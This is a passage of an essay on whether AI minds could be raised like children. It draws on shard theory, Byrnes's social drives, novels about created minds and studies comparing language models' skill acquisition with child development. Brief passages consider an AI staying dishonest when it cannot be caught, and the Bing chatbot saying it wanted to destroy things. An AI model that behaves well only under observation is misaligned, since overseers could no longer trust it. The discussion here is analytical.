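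Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models pick participants' actual responses less often than base models do. Post-trained models might be more certain of their answers, and so miss the randomness in human behaviour, but that alone would not make them pick the actual responses less often. The drop was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. The researchers suggest that people reason with shortcuts and biases, which base models learn from text and which training for correct answers then overwrites.

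They also tried describing each participant to the models, including age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The descriptions changed the match by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction, even in studies of development, where age is known to matter. Perhaps the models could not use these facts as a human mind does, or perhaps the participant's earlier answers in the same transcript had already revealed most of the same information.

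Two other papers have similar findings. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base models and their post-trained versions continue the same openings, and reports that post-training moves the wording away from that of a large body of human text. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) covers games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation.

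Both sides of the dispute can use these results. Base models have learned a good deal about human behaviour from text alone, but a comparatively short period of further training removes some of their resemblance to people, which suggests that human-like responses are less firmly fixed in a model than in a person. None of the experiments examined the mechanism behind the responses. A model could also predict perfectly that people punch back without tending to do so itself, particularly once its developers have trained it to answer as a polite assistant.

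Post-training can also make a model more human-like. Researchers fine-tuned a language model called Centaur on an earlier, smaller collection of the same kind of transcripts. In experiments outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations. So a model's resemblance to people depends partly on what its developers train it for. This fits fairly well with Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson, but less well with his picture of programmers writing each response by hand.

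### How much of human values is inborn

The lever argument also depends on how much inborn structure a human child relies on to learn values from its upbringing. If human values require many specialised inborn drives, an AI without them will be hard to raise, but if those values grow out of a few simple rewards and a powerful general ability to learn, an AI might need much less built in.

Byrnes emphasizes what is inborn. He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers, the latter consisting mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* places our innate social reactions in the steering part. A later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, describes two of them. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. "Approval Reward" is the special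 case in which the friend is thinking about you, and Byrnes believes it develops into pride and a wish to be liked. Both have hostile counterparts, directed at enemies, which he would leave out of an AI.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who also work on AI safety, argue that most of the brain begins in a nearly random state and that a person's concepts form in places that can't be predicted from the genome. The genome therefore can't attach fear directly to the idea of death, or affection to the idea of a friend. But it can provide crude reward circuits, such as one that reacts to sugar. When a hungry baby happens to drink apple juice, she gets a reward, which strengthens whatever led her to the juice. As she learns more about the world, she begins to look for juice that is out of sight, and later to plan how to get it.

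Pope and Turner call the resulting influence on her decisions a "shard". CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner then worked, applies the idea to friendship. A friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit him or tell him a joke. A shard has the most influence in situations like those that formed it. This would explain why most people would ruin a good pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few would send the price of the shoes to save a child far away.

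One objection is that twin studies find even political attitudes to be partly heritable. But there can hardly be a gene for supporting a particular party, and Turner replied that genes may act through general features of learning, as they presumably do with mathematical ability. Heritability shows that genes affect values, but it doesn't show that a separate circuit evolved for each value. However, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, suggests that evolution probably gave the brain many highly specific training signals, each helping an animal learn what its way of life requires.

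Both sides think the genome supplies rewards and experience turns them into values, but they disagree about how many rewards there are and how specialised they are. In a post on the desire for social status, Byrnes grants that no genetic mechanism could be specific enough to make people want status as such. Pope and Turner suggest that an inborn circuit might detect smiles, which would already be a simple social drive.

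Under both views, good parenting is not enough by itself. If Pope and Turner are right, a baby who got no reward from sugar or smiles would not come to value juice or friends through those rewards. Byrnes argues roughly that suitable social instincts plus suitable life experience produce an AI with good values. He at first considers ignoring an AI's "childhood" altogether, because an AI that keeps learning will adapt to the world it later lives in, as grown children do when they move to a distant city. But he adds that people from different cultures keep different ideas of a good life, that severe neglect in Romanian orphanages did terrible harm, and that an AI might do something irreversible before later experience could correct it.

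Even an AI with the right drives might not behave as people do. Byrnes worries that sympathy on its own could lead a very powerful AI to keep everyone drugged and blissful. He is unsure whether the desire for approval would keep an AI honest. It may work on people partly because they might be caught, and an AI that could always avoid being caught would lose that motive. But people also act well out of pride when nobody could find out, and he thinks an AI might too.

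Language models don't fit either theory very well. Pre-training consists only of prediction, without sugar, smiles or approval. Its nearest human equivalent is probably absorbing values through imitation and culture, which Pope and Turner left out of their account. The dispute over inborn drives therefore matters most for the brain-like AI that Byrnes has in mind, which nobody has built yet.

### Finding out what a system responds to

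Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against anyone who reasons from children alone that a loving home would make an AI kind. Novelists can avoid the problem by giving a created mind the machinery it needs, but an engineer has to find out what machinery an AI has. The argument does not show that a particular AI would be indifferent to how people treat it. Whether it would be depends on f, which developers can investigate directly in a system they can copy.

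For example, a developer could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same courteous replies, but give the first copy conversations with patient users and the second conversations with insulting ones. The developer would adjust the weights only to make the replies more probable, then compare how the two copies treat people in new situations. If the second copy were ruder, it would have responded to mistreatment somewhat as a child might. But it could just as easily be the more courteous one, because it was trained only to stay polite when insulted.

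## Created minds in fiction as tests of educability

Nobody has yet raised an artificial mind from infancy to adulthood, but philosophers and novelists have been imagining such an upbringing for more than 250 years. An author can, for instance, close off an invented pupil's senses or leave it without a caregiver, which no school could do to a child. But the author also decides what the pupil is like at the start and how it turns out, so it is hard to tell how much the upbringing contributed.

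### Condillac's statue

In his *Treatise on the Sensations* (1754), the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac imagined a marble statue organised internally like a human being, with a mind that has never had an idea. The marble blocks every sensation until Condillac chooses to open one of the senses. He begins with smell, because it seems to contribute least to human knowledge, and holds a rose to the statue's nose.

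The statue knows nothing about flowers or noses, so as far as it can tell, it is the smell of the rose. No other sensation competes with the smell, so it takes up the statue's whole capacity to feel. Condillac calls this attention. When he takes the rose away, an impression of the smell remains, which is memory. If he then offers a carnation, the statue can attend to the present smell and the remembered one together and notice that they differ, so it now compares and judges. If it smells something foul while it remembers the rose, it becomes uneasy, and its unease turns into desire. Condillac concludes that a mind with one sense already has every mental power of a mind with five.

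He then gives the statue hearing, taste and sight, but it still has no idea that anything exists besides itself. It gets that idea from touch. When the statue puts a hand on its own chest, it feels the contact in both the hand and the chest. When it puts the hand on a stone, it feels the contact only in the hand, so it learns that the stone is not part of it.

Condillac tried to go further than the English philosopher John Locke, who had argued in 1690 that people have no inborn ideas. Locke thought all our ideas come from sensation and from reflection on what our own minds do, but he largely took for granted the mind's abilities to remember and compare. Condillac wanted to show that these abilities also develop out of sensation.

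Condillac assumed a good deal in order to show this. His statue can retain impressions and find some of them pleasant, which ordinary marble cannot do. He also asked his readers to imagine themselves exactly in the statue's place, so the results come from adults who have been comparing things all their lives. Only the claim that touch teaches the eyes to judge shape and distance had much outside support. In 1728 the surgeon William Cheselden had described a boy of about thirteen, blind since early infancy, who could not tell shapes apart or judge distances when Cheselden first removed his cataracts. Condillac discussed this case, which, unlike his thought experiment, could have turned out differently.

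### The education of Frankenstein's creature

In *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818), Mary Shelley gives her created mind all its senses at once. Victor Frankenstein, a student, assembles a creature from parts of dead bodies, brings him to life and runs away in disgust. The creature later tells Victor how he educated himself.

At first Frankenstein's creature sees, hears, feels and smells everything together, and he takes a long time to tell the senses apart. He finds a fire that some beggars have left, enjoys its warmth and puts his hand into the embers. He then works out that wet wood will burn once the fire has dried it.

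The creature learns language by eavesdropping. From a hovel built against a cottage, he watches the De Lacey family through a crack in the wall and notices that the sounds they make can cause smiles or sadness. He learns "fire", "milk", "bread" and "wood" by matching sounds to the things around them, but words such as "good" and "unhappy" take him longer. When a young Arabian woman called Safie joins the household, the son, Felix, teaches her French. The creature follows the lessons through the wall and improves faster than she does. Felix's textbook is Volney's *Ruins of Empires*, a survey of how civilisations rise and fall. From it the creature learns that people respect one another for wealth and noble birth, neither of which he has.

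Victor Frankenstein's creature finds three books in the woods. Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* introduces him to private feeling and despair, and a volume of Plutarch's *Lives* introduces him to public virtue. He reads the third, Milton's *Paradise Lost*, as true history. He compares himself first with Adam, whom God made and cared for, and then with Satan, because he envies the cottagers' happiness. He also reads Victor's journal, which he found in the pocket of a coat he had taken. It describes how Victor made him and how much the work disgusted Victor.

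When the creature finally speaks to someone, he chooses old De Lacey, who is blind and listens kindly. Then the others come in, and Felix beats the creature with a stick. Soon afterwards the creature pulls a drowning girl out of a river, and the man with her shoots him. He decides to seize a small boy and bring him up as a friend, reasoning that a young child has not yet learned to be prejudiced. The boy screams, calls him a monster and turns out to be Victor's brother, and the creature strangles him.

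### Locke and Rousseau

Locke also wrote a handbook for parents, *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693). He compared a child to white paper or wax, and claimed that nine people in ten are what they are, good or bad, because of their education. He advised parents to rely on esteem and disgrace more than on beating, since children strongly want the good opinion of those they live with. Frankenstein's creature would have been well suited to this method, because he wants the cottagers' good opinion so much that he secretly gathers their firewood. But they never find out who does it, and everyone who sees him treats him as a disgrace whatever he has done.

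In *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau described how a tutor should bring up an imaginary boy, Emile. *Frankenstein, Emile, ChatGPT* (Dishon, 2025) compares this upbringing with that of Frankenstein's creature. Rousseau believed that children are naturally good and that society corrupts them, so the first education should be "purely negative", protecting a child from vice and error without preaching. The tutor still controls Emile's surroundings and arranges for his actions to have instructive consequences, which Emile must believe are natural. In one episode, Emile plants beans and waters them every day, then finds that the gardener has torn them up. The gardener complains that Emile ruined melons already sown there. Emile thinks he has had bad luck, but his tutor let it happen to teach him what property is.

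Dishon points out that Rousseau uses "natural" both for what happens when nobody interferes and for an ideal that takes a great deal of interference to achieve. The education of Frankenstein's creature is natural only in the first sense. Emile gets his first book, *Robinson Crusoe*, at about twelve, when his tutor thinks he is ready, while the creature reads *Paradise Lost* within a year of coming to life, with nobody to tell him it is a poem.

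Dishon sees two ways of relating the novels. Shelley may be mocking Rousseau's hope of secretly managing everything a child experiences, or she may be warning readers about what happens when nobody manages any of it. The second reading seems to fit the plot better, since the creature learns to speak and read without a teacher, and only his dealings with other people go wrong.

### Nature, neglect or reception

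Frankenstein's creature blames his violence on unhappiness. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend", he tells Victor, and he complains that no father watched over his infancy. In *Digital People*, Perkowitz (2004) agrees that the creature lacked a social education. He contrasts him with Yod, the android in Marge Piercy's novel *He, She and It*, who becomes less violent through his ties to his maker and other people. Perkowitz suggests that real artificial beings may also have to grow up among people.

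The creature is not an impartial witness, because when he gives this account he has killed a child and is trying to persuade Victor to make him a wife. He promises that happiness will make him virtuous again. Victor begins to build the wife but then destroys her, so nobody finds out whether happiness would have had that effect.

Victor prefers to think that he made a devil, and the popular version of the story presents the creature that way. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov called the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers the "Frankenstein complex". In the 1931 film, Frankenstein's assistant steals a criminal's brain for the body, which gives the creature a bad nature from the start and makes his education almost irrelevant. Shelley's creature, by contrast, stops stealing the De Laceys' food when he realises that they are hungry too, long before anyone could have taught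 him to be considerate. This counts against the idea that he is naturally evil, but his early kindness is no evidence about education either, because Shelley gave it to him from the start.

Another possibility is that people make the creature a monster by how they react to him. Dishon takes this view, and notes that people in the novel can hardly help their horror at his face. The creature's visit to the blind De Lacey is the closest the book comes to a controlled comparison. De Lacey hears him without seeing him and is sympathetic, but minutes later Felix sees him and reaches for a stick. Victor could have prepared people to meet the creature, as Dishon suggests, but even a devoted father might not have prevented Felix's reaction.

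The neglect and reception readings call for different remedies. In the comments on a Cosmos Institute essay about the novel, a reader objected that the creature had repeatedly taken part in human life, people had rejected him every time, and he had drawn the obvious conclusion. The essay's author replied that the creature had lacked correction, someone to say "no" or "that hurt". The reader seems right, at least about the murders. The creature knows that killing is wrong and later feels terrible remorse, so he would have learned nothing new from a lesson on the subject.

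### From the creature to a chatbot

Dishon uses these comparisons to interpret a long conversation between *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Roose asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the part of a personality that people hide. It first answered that it probably had nothing to hide. When he insisted, it wrote that it wanted to destroy things and told him, "I just want to love you and be loved by you". Many readers thought Roose had uncovered what the chatbot was really like.

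Dishon traces the answers to three influences. The pre-training text probably included a good deal about dark desires and about AI systems that have them. Microsoft had fine-tuned the chatbot to be conversational, and at one stage the chatbot ended every reply with a string of questions, such as whether Roose trusted it and liked it. Finally, Roose was deliberately steering it towards strange answers. Dishon concludes that Roose helped produce the hidden nature he was looking for, much as the people who meet Frankenstein's creature help make him a monster. Microsoft later changed the fine-tuning to make the chatbot less personal.

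He suggests that people may see pre-training as a kind of natural learning in Rousseau's sense, because it is unstructured and its results are hard to predict. The creature behind the cottage wall seems a closer match. He learns from conversations between other people, and nobody checks how he interprets them. But he listens because he is lonely, whereas a model's training only adjusts it to predict the next word. The creature also looks for a likeness of himself in *Paradise Lost* and finds it in Satan. Similarly, a language model's training data includes many stories in which an AI turns on its makers, and some developers now add stories about AIs that behave well.

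Dishon argues that the real novelty of these systems is their "artificial emotions", meaning the emotions people attribute to them. He doesn't claim that the chatbot felt anything. His evidence is two novels and Roose's conversation with the chatbot, which cannot show how much each of the three influences contributed. Microsoft could have found out by putting Roose's questions to the same model before fine-tuning and after several different kinds of fine-tuning.

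### Chiang's digients

Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) follows a group of created minds for more than ten years. A company called Blue Gamma sells digients, software pets that live in a virtual world and learn to talk. A new digient knows almost nothing and needs a few months to learn to see and to control its limbs. The company runs it at high speed during this stage, so the months take about a week. It then runs in real time, because it has to learn language and social behaviour from people. Trainers such as Ana, a former zookeeper, reward it with praise, virtual food and a rub on the head.

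Blue Gamma has bred these minds to be teachable and good-tempered. When a digient seems especially resentful of Ana or its playmates, she reports it, and the company leaves that digient's genome out of the next generation. Upbringing still makes a difference. Marco and Polo have identical genomes, but Marco, who is two years older, is outgoing, while Polo is cautious. Lessons can also go wrong. One owner praises her digient, Natasha, for hugging a playmate who has fallen over and is crying. Natasha promptly pushes somebody else over, hugs him and looks round for praise.

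As the digients grow up, they learn to read, do homework and make friends with human teenagers. Marco wants to become a corporation so that he will be legally independent, but his owner, Derek, thinks he isn't old enough. Then a maker of sex dolls offers to pay for software the digients badly need. In return, it wants copies of digients so that it can edit their "reward maps", the settings that determine what they enjoy. When Derek tells Marco about the offer, they argue about whether an independent Marco could edit his own reward map. Derek says that anyone planning to do that isn't ready for independence. Marco answers that he doesn't want to edit it, only to be free to, and that being ready cannot just mean agreeing with Derek. Derek admits that Marco is right. Marco also sees nothing wrong with letting the doll maker edit a digient that has consented, since Blue Gamma chose what he likes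 now.

This complicates Heslep's requirement that an educable being be capable of voluntary action. Marco can give reasons for his choices and change his mind, though he did not choose the desires behind them. Children do not choose their first desires either, but a company designed Marco's to sell a product.

A group of hobbyists in the story orders an alien species of digient, the Xenotherians, with three legs, two tentacles and a personality very different from that of Blue Gamma's pets. The hobbyists raise them in isolation and speak only a dialect of Lojban, an artificial language, in front of them. Most of the hobbyists give up within a few years. When Derek finally sees a video of the Xenotherians, he cannot understand it.

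A rival company designs its digients, which run on an engine called Sophonce, to learn from software with hardly any human attention. Most turn out so disturbed that the designers discard them. The few successes will study happily for weeks at high speed, and they beat the other breeds at mathematics. One, Drayta, is brilliant at logic puzzles but can only repeat "Wanna solve puzzles" when another digient tries to make friends with him. Another, Andro, makes a good personal assistant but will work only for the man who trained him. Producing an Andro who will work for anybody takes several years of going back to earlier versions and retraining them.

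Researchers also copy digients who can already read, put them on private islands with plenty of books and teaching software, and run the islands at high speed with no human carers, hoping to see a civilisation develop. At first the digients follow their previous school timetable out of habit. Then they start treating every object as a toy, lose their skills, and wander in friendly bands. The researchers add rewards for work and hardships for idleness, which keeps some groups from going wild, but no group makes any technological progress.

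The researchers conclude that something is missing from the genome of the Origami digients, the breed that makes up most of the island population. Derek thinks they have overlooked the obvious explanation, that minds need other minds to cultivate them, and he compares the digients to children in orphanages. But Chiang also includes some evidence for the researchers. Years later, half of the Origami digients with devoted owners stop developing, possibly because of a quirk in their genome. Derek's comparison is also a little unfair, because his own digients only have to join their owners' civilisation, not found one.

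By the end, even the digients with good carers are left in an empty virtual world, because almost everyone has moved to a newer one that the digients' software cannot enter. In *The Moth and the Bat*, Yaziji (2024) blames digital capitalism for making the digients obsolete.

### Whether experience can be compressed

To pay for new software, Ana shows the digients to a company whose researchers hope to build a pure intellect with no body or emotions, but they aren't interested. She reflects afterwards that creating the common sense that comes from twenty years in the world takes twenty years, because "experience is algorithmically incompressible".

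The phrase comes from mathematics. A string of symbols x is incompressible if no computer program shorter than x can print it, or

K(x) ≥ length of x

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million repetitions of "01" are easy to compress, since a one-line program will print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly cannot be compressed. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by that much.

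Taken literally, Ana's claim is false, because experience has regularities that a series of coin tosses lacks. A child sees the same kitchen every morning, and dropped cups always fall. Learning is largely finding such regularities, which is why any good predictor can also compress. If a language model gives the next token a probability p, a coding scheme needs about −log₂ p bits to record that token, which is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9.

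She may mean instead that no step can be skipped, because each year's lessons build on those of the year before. But such a process still finishes sooner on a faster computer, as the digients' first months do. Blue Gamma slows its digients down only when they need human company. The twenty years are therefore the time their human carers need, and would not apply in the same way to digients raised by other digients. The twenty years would not have to be repeated either, because a trained digient can be copied. Once Andro's trainer has a version that will work for anyone, the company sells hundreds of thousands of copies.

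The philosopher Catherine Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, agrees with Ana. She notes that developers say they "train" models, never that they "teach" them, and compares the process to an old-fashioned schoolroom where pupils get a rap on the knuckles for wrong answers. Such pupils can repeat information but can't do much with it. A child learns what "cup" means by drinking from one, and Stinson expects that a machine with general intelligence would also need senses, a body and a social life. When she was writing, GPT-4 could produce "banal but passable" philosophy papers. She saw little reason to think that more data and faster processors alone would lead to general intelligence, and thought developers might be near the limit of the data they could find and the computing they could afford.

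This is out of date as a description of what models can do. By 2026 language models could write and debug long programs and prove theorems that no mathematician had proved, after months of training rather than decades. The size of DeepSeek's corpus suggests that developers also found more to train on than she expected. Her claim about scaling is harder to judge, because she said "alone" and developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They also let models practise with tools, such as by running their own code and reading the error messages. Using tools is a limited way of acting on the world, and it gives the model more to learn from than a teacher's questions. The results still count against the idea that understanding always requires a body, at least in mathematics and programming, but they are much weaker evidence about skills such as changing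 a baby's nappy.

They also refute Ana if she meant that nobody could produce a competent mind quickly. But the model's training still depended on people's experience, because the model learned from an enormous amount of writing whose authors had already done much of the compressing. An engineer who spends ten years finding out why a certain type of bridge fails can explain it in a page, and the model needs only the page. On this account, models should be weakest where people learn from experience and rarely write down what they have learned. For example, a nurse may know from the way a patient is sitting that something is wrong, without being able to say what she noticed.

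Stinson also takes the story to suggest that people who have brought an AI up well might start to trust it with its own decisions, as parents do with a teenager. She finds it odd to suppose that a machine could understand people well enough to manipulate them but not realise that they don't want endless paperclips. The detached lever argument answers this, since a machine might realise it and still have nothing in it that makes it care. Ana can trust Jax, the digient she has raised, partly because Blue Gamma spent years weeding out digients that nobody would have trusted.

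### A mind taught by literature

Richard Powers's novel *Galatea 2.2* (1995) describes training that is closer to how language models learn. A novelist, also called Richard Powers, helps a scientist train a neural network for a bet that within ten months it can do as well as a graduate student in an English literature exam. After several versions fail, they build one that Powers names Helen. He reads to her for hours, and she begins to ask questions, including what she looks like and where she comes from.

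Helen knows the world only through books, and Powers has shielded her from most of its cruelty. When she asks about what he has left out, he gives her the news. After reading about a motorist who has a stroke at the wheel and the stranger who attacks him for it, she stops speaking. She returns for the examination, which is on a speech from *The Tempest* about an island full of music. She answers that human beings can hear such music, and can hold things and break them, while she has never felt at home here, and then she shuts herself down.

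A language model of 2026 could write a competent essay on the same speech, so if Powers meant that a machine cannot learn to discuss books by reading them, he was too cautious. But Helen loses because she no longer wants to go on. Powers gave her that capacity for despair, and nothing in her design explains why a network trained on sentences would mind being left out of the world those sentences describe.

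### What a story can show

In 2007 Yudkowsky wrote an essay against what he called generalising from fictional evidence. People who discuss the future of AI often bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and reason as if the films were recorded cases, even though they don't believe the events happened. Writers choose events because they make a good story, so the events are not a sample of anything. A scriptwriter also has to decide what the robot does next, even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". Each vivid detail that makes a scene more convincing also makes it less likely to come true.

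The American philosopher Catherine Elgin defends fiction in *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014). She points out that laboratory experiments are artificial too. A chemist purifies a sample and shuts out everything that might interfere, to make one feature easy to see. Jane Austen does something similar when she confines a novel to a few families in a country village, where the reader can watch how they judge one another without the distraction of wars or epidemics. On Elgin's view, a novel works like a paint sample. It draws attention to a feature, but the reader still has to check whether the world has that feature.

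The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky objects to using stories as evidence of what will happen, while Elgin values them for what they help people notice. But Elgin's defence depends on readers being able to check a story against their own experience. Austen's readers have met vain fathers and tactless neighbours, so they can tell when she gets one wrong. Nobody has met a mind with completely different machinery, so readers can't tell whether an author has portrayed one accurately.

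Perhaps for this reason, authors seldom attempt one. The table separates what each author put into the mind from what its upbringing added.

| Created mind | What the author built in | What the upbringing supplied | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condillac's statue | Human organs, pleasure and pain, lasting impressions | One sense at a time | Memory, judgment and desire, then knowledge of an outside world |
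| Frankenstein's creature | Human body parts, kindness, loneliness, a terrifying face | Overheard talk, a few books, beatings | Eloquence, then murder |
| Blue Gamma's digients | Curiosity, good temper, a love of praise | Years of play, affection and lessons | Friendships, hobbies, a wish for independence |
| Sophonce digients | Obsessiveness, little interest in company | Tutoring software | Great skill at one thing |
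| Helen | The ability to learn from language, curiosity, a capacity for despair | Literature, then the news | One examination answer, then silence |

Victor Frankenstein made his creature out of human remains, and in Ted Chiang's "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", Blue Gamma bred its software pets, called digients, to respond to teachers. Unsurprisingly, both respond to the way people treat them, so neither case tests whether an upbringing would work on a mind built very differently from ours. The Sophonce digients come closer to testing this. Affection has little effect on them, except for Andro, who becomes attached to one man. The Xenotherians might have been a real test, but they run on the same engine as Blue Gamma's digients, and Chiang never shows what they have learned.

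The stories are more useful as a source of experiments. In Chiang's novella, a digient called Coco becomes naughty at eighteen months. Her owner twice restores her to a version saved before the trouble began, and the naughtiness returns both times, though it takes a little longer the second time. Another character, Ana, tells the owner that many digients go through this phase and that it probably can't be avoided. The result is fictional, but developers could run a similar test on a language model by training one saved version several times on the same material, in a different order each time, and checking whether the same changes appear.

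## Whether models develop in stages as children do

When Ana calls Coco's naughtiness a phase, she means roughly what parents mean when they say it about a misbehaving two-year-old. Piaget used "stage" more strictly, for steps that must come in a fixed order. Most children say "milk" before they say "Tuesday", but this is not a change of stage, because a child could learn the two words in the opposite order.

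### What a stage theory claims

Piaget's stages come in a fixed order, and no child can skip one because each grows out of the one before. Each stage also reorganises a child's thinking, so many abilities change together.

If someone pours lemonade from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, a five-year-old will usually say there is now more lemonade. An eight-year-old will say the amount is the same, and may add that you could pour it back. Piaget thought the older child had learned to reverse an action in her head, and he expected this to change how she reasons about clay and rows of coins as well. Kohlberg later made similar claims about moral reasoning.

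Even children fit Piaget's theory imperfectly. They typically learn that spreading out a row of coins doesn't change how many there are well before they learn that squashing a ball of clay doesn't change its weight. Because babies under about eight months don't search for hidden objects, Piaget thought they didn't know the objects still existed. But the psychologist Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues found that younger babies look longer at a screen that seems to swing straight through a hidden box, as if this surprised them. So a model that does not develop in Piaget's stages could still resemble real children.

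### The order in which models acquire skills

Researchers can test a model's saved versions one after another, much as a psychologist might test one child every month. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, did this with ten models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Their "implicit curriculum hypothesis" is that models learn skills in a stable order during pre-training, and learn combined skills after their simpler parts, even though nobody has arranged the text from easy to hard.

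They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 saved versions of each model, from up to the first trillion tokens of training, and noted when its accuracy on each task first passed 80 per cent. They then compared the resulting orders, two models at a time, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, this is

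ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's places in the two orders. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. If two models learn five tasks in the same order except that the second and third change places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation ρ ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81. The models learned early to copy strings such as "gTpigTHK" and to work out whom a simple pronoun refers to. They next learned to change capitals to small letters, followed by word forms, translation, and finally many harder tasks, including multi-step arithmetic. The correlation could be high even when the training text differed, as it was 0.87 between Crystal, trained on a lot of computer code, and Amber, trained mostly on ordinary language.

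The agreement depends on what counts as having a skill. When the researchers instead counted a skill as learned once a model first reached half of its own best score, the mean correlation fell to about 0.53. They prefer the fixed standard because a model that never gets more than 10 per cent right would reach half its best at 5 per cent without being able to do the task. That seems reasonable, but a fixed standard can make gradual learning look sudden, since even a model that improves steadily from 0 to 100 per cent crosses 80 per cent at one particular moment. These results therefore support a fixed sequence, but they don't test whether anything reorganises.

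The evidence that composite tasks depend on their components is mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the ability to do the composite task appeared no earlier than the ability to do its components. In 19 cases it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. All three involved finding a first letter, and the test's design may explain them. The example of the simple task gives the model a whole sentence, while the composite tasks use single words, so the simple task may have been harder.

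Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how a model's accuracy on a composite task would rise during training, using only its internal activity and its progress on other tasks. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 per cent of the variation, depending on the model. When they predicted from the simple tasks alone, the average error grew by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining skills may therefore be partly a separate skill. This fits Piaget's view that a new stage coordinates older abilities, but it is far from showing that a model's thinking reorganises.

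### Whether it is a child's order

The models learn some skills in a different order from children. Children say "running" and "dogs" years before they can change small letters to capitals, and most can add before they can translate into French.

The resemblance is closer in mathematics. Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that models acquire mathematical skills in an order that correlates with the school curriculum, even though the training data came in random order. This could be due to the structure of mathematics rather than any likeness between models and children. Long division includes subtraction, so almost any learner of both will probably manage subtraction first.

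Earlier comparisons concentrated on language. Chang and Bergen, in *Word acquisition in neural language models* (2022), found that a word's frequency had far more effect on when models learned it than on when children did. Children quickly learn words for things they can see and hold. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition: do children and language models follow similar learning stages?*, trained 48 small models and compared them with 54 children aged between 18 months and six years. The models learned grammatical skills in a consistent order and shared some, but not all, of the children's stages. Even the skills the models mastered last had been improving since the first steps of training. This counts against reorganisation, at least for grammar in these models, because the later skills did not have to wait for the earlier ones to finish.

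Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, made a broader comparison. They set models that take both pictures and text beside 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, on six tasks including mathematics, vocabulary and mental rotation. The children did not all see the same questions, because the test chose questions to suit each child. To compare them anyway, the researchers estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question, so that in the simplest version

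P(correct) = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering it correctly, and a child whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance.

Tasks that were hard for the children tended to be hard for the larger models too, but the match was much weaker for individual questions within a task. Children did relatively better on addition, and models on fractions. In mental rotation, children did better with flat shapes and models with solid ones. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in this part of the analysis correctly, but all the models scored close to chance on mental rotation.

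On mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about other people's minds, the smallest models' wrong answers resembled those of the less able children, who were often younger. But a small model has finished its training and will not become a large one, so comparing models of different sizes is more like testing adults of different abilities than following children as they develop.

### Advanced skills without the basic ones

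If later stages depend on earlier ones, a mind that fails tasks an infant can do should also fail tasks that require an adolescent's abilities. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this on 230 models that take pictures as well as text. They used 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, which they sorted by Piaget's stages. The table gives some of the scores for people, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and Alibaba's QVQ-72B-Preview.

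| Ability | Piaget's stage, according to Li and colleagues | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Infancy | 88% | 53% | 57% | 53% |
| Seeing what others see | From about 7 | 92% | 43% | 55% | 83% |
| Knowing that pouring leaves the amount unchanged, and similar | From about 7 | 89% | 70% | 78% | 81% |
| Understanding what others want | From about 11 | 82% | 85% | 88% | 31% |
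| Using tools | From about 11 | 92% | 97% | 98% | 95% |

GPT-4o did better than people at the last two abilities and far worse at the first two. Across the models, three of the infant abilities correlated only weakly with most of the later ones. Larger models were not much better at most of the early abilities, and they tended to be worse at seeing what others see.

There are several reasons for caution. Toddlers use spoons, and at 18 months many can tell what an adult was trying to do, so it is odd to place tool use and understanding intentions in adolescence. One test of hidden objects requires the model to follow a ball under shuffled cups, which takes more than knowing that the ball still exists. QVQ's profile on two of the abilities is nearly the opposite of GPT-4o's. Li and colleagues also found that most of their 12 abilities, including the infant ones, predicted how well a model scored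 on other public tests. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the early abilities contribute nothing to later ones, although a model that simply has better vision might score higher on everything.

A defender of Piaget could also reply that the models lack the advanced abilities and have only learned what the answers usually look like. To test this, the researchers altered the pictures in 45 of their questions so that the opposite answer became correct. For example, if the original photograph showed a bridge that only seems to narrow into the distance, the altered picture would show one that really does get narrower. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original questions but worse than chance on the altered ones, as expected if they had recognised a familiar kind of picture. People did about equally well on both.

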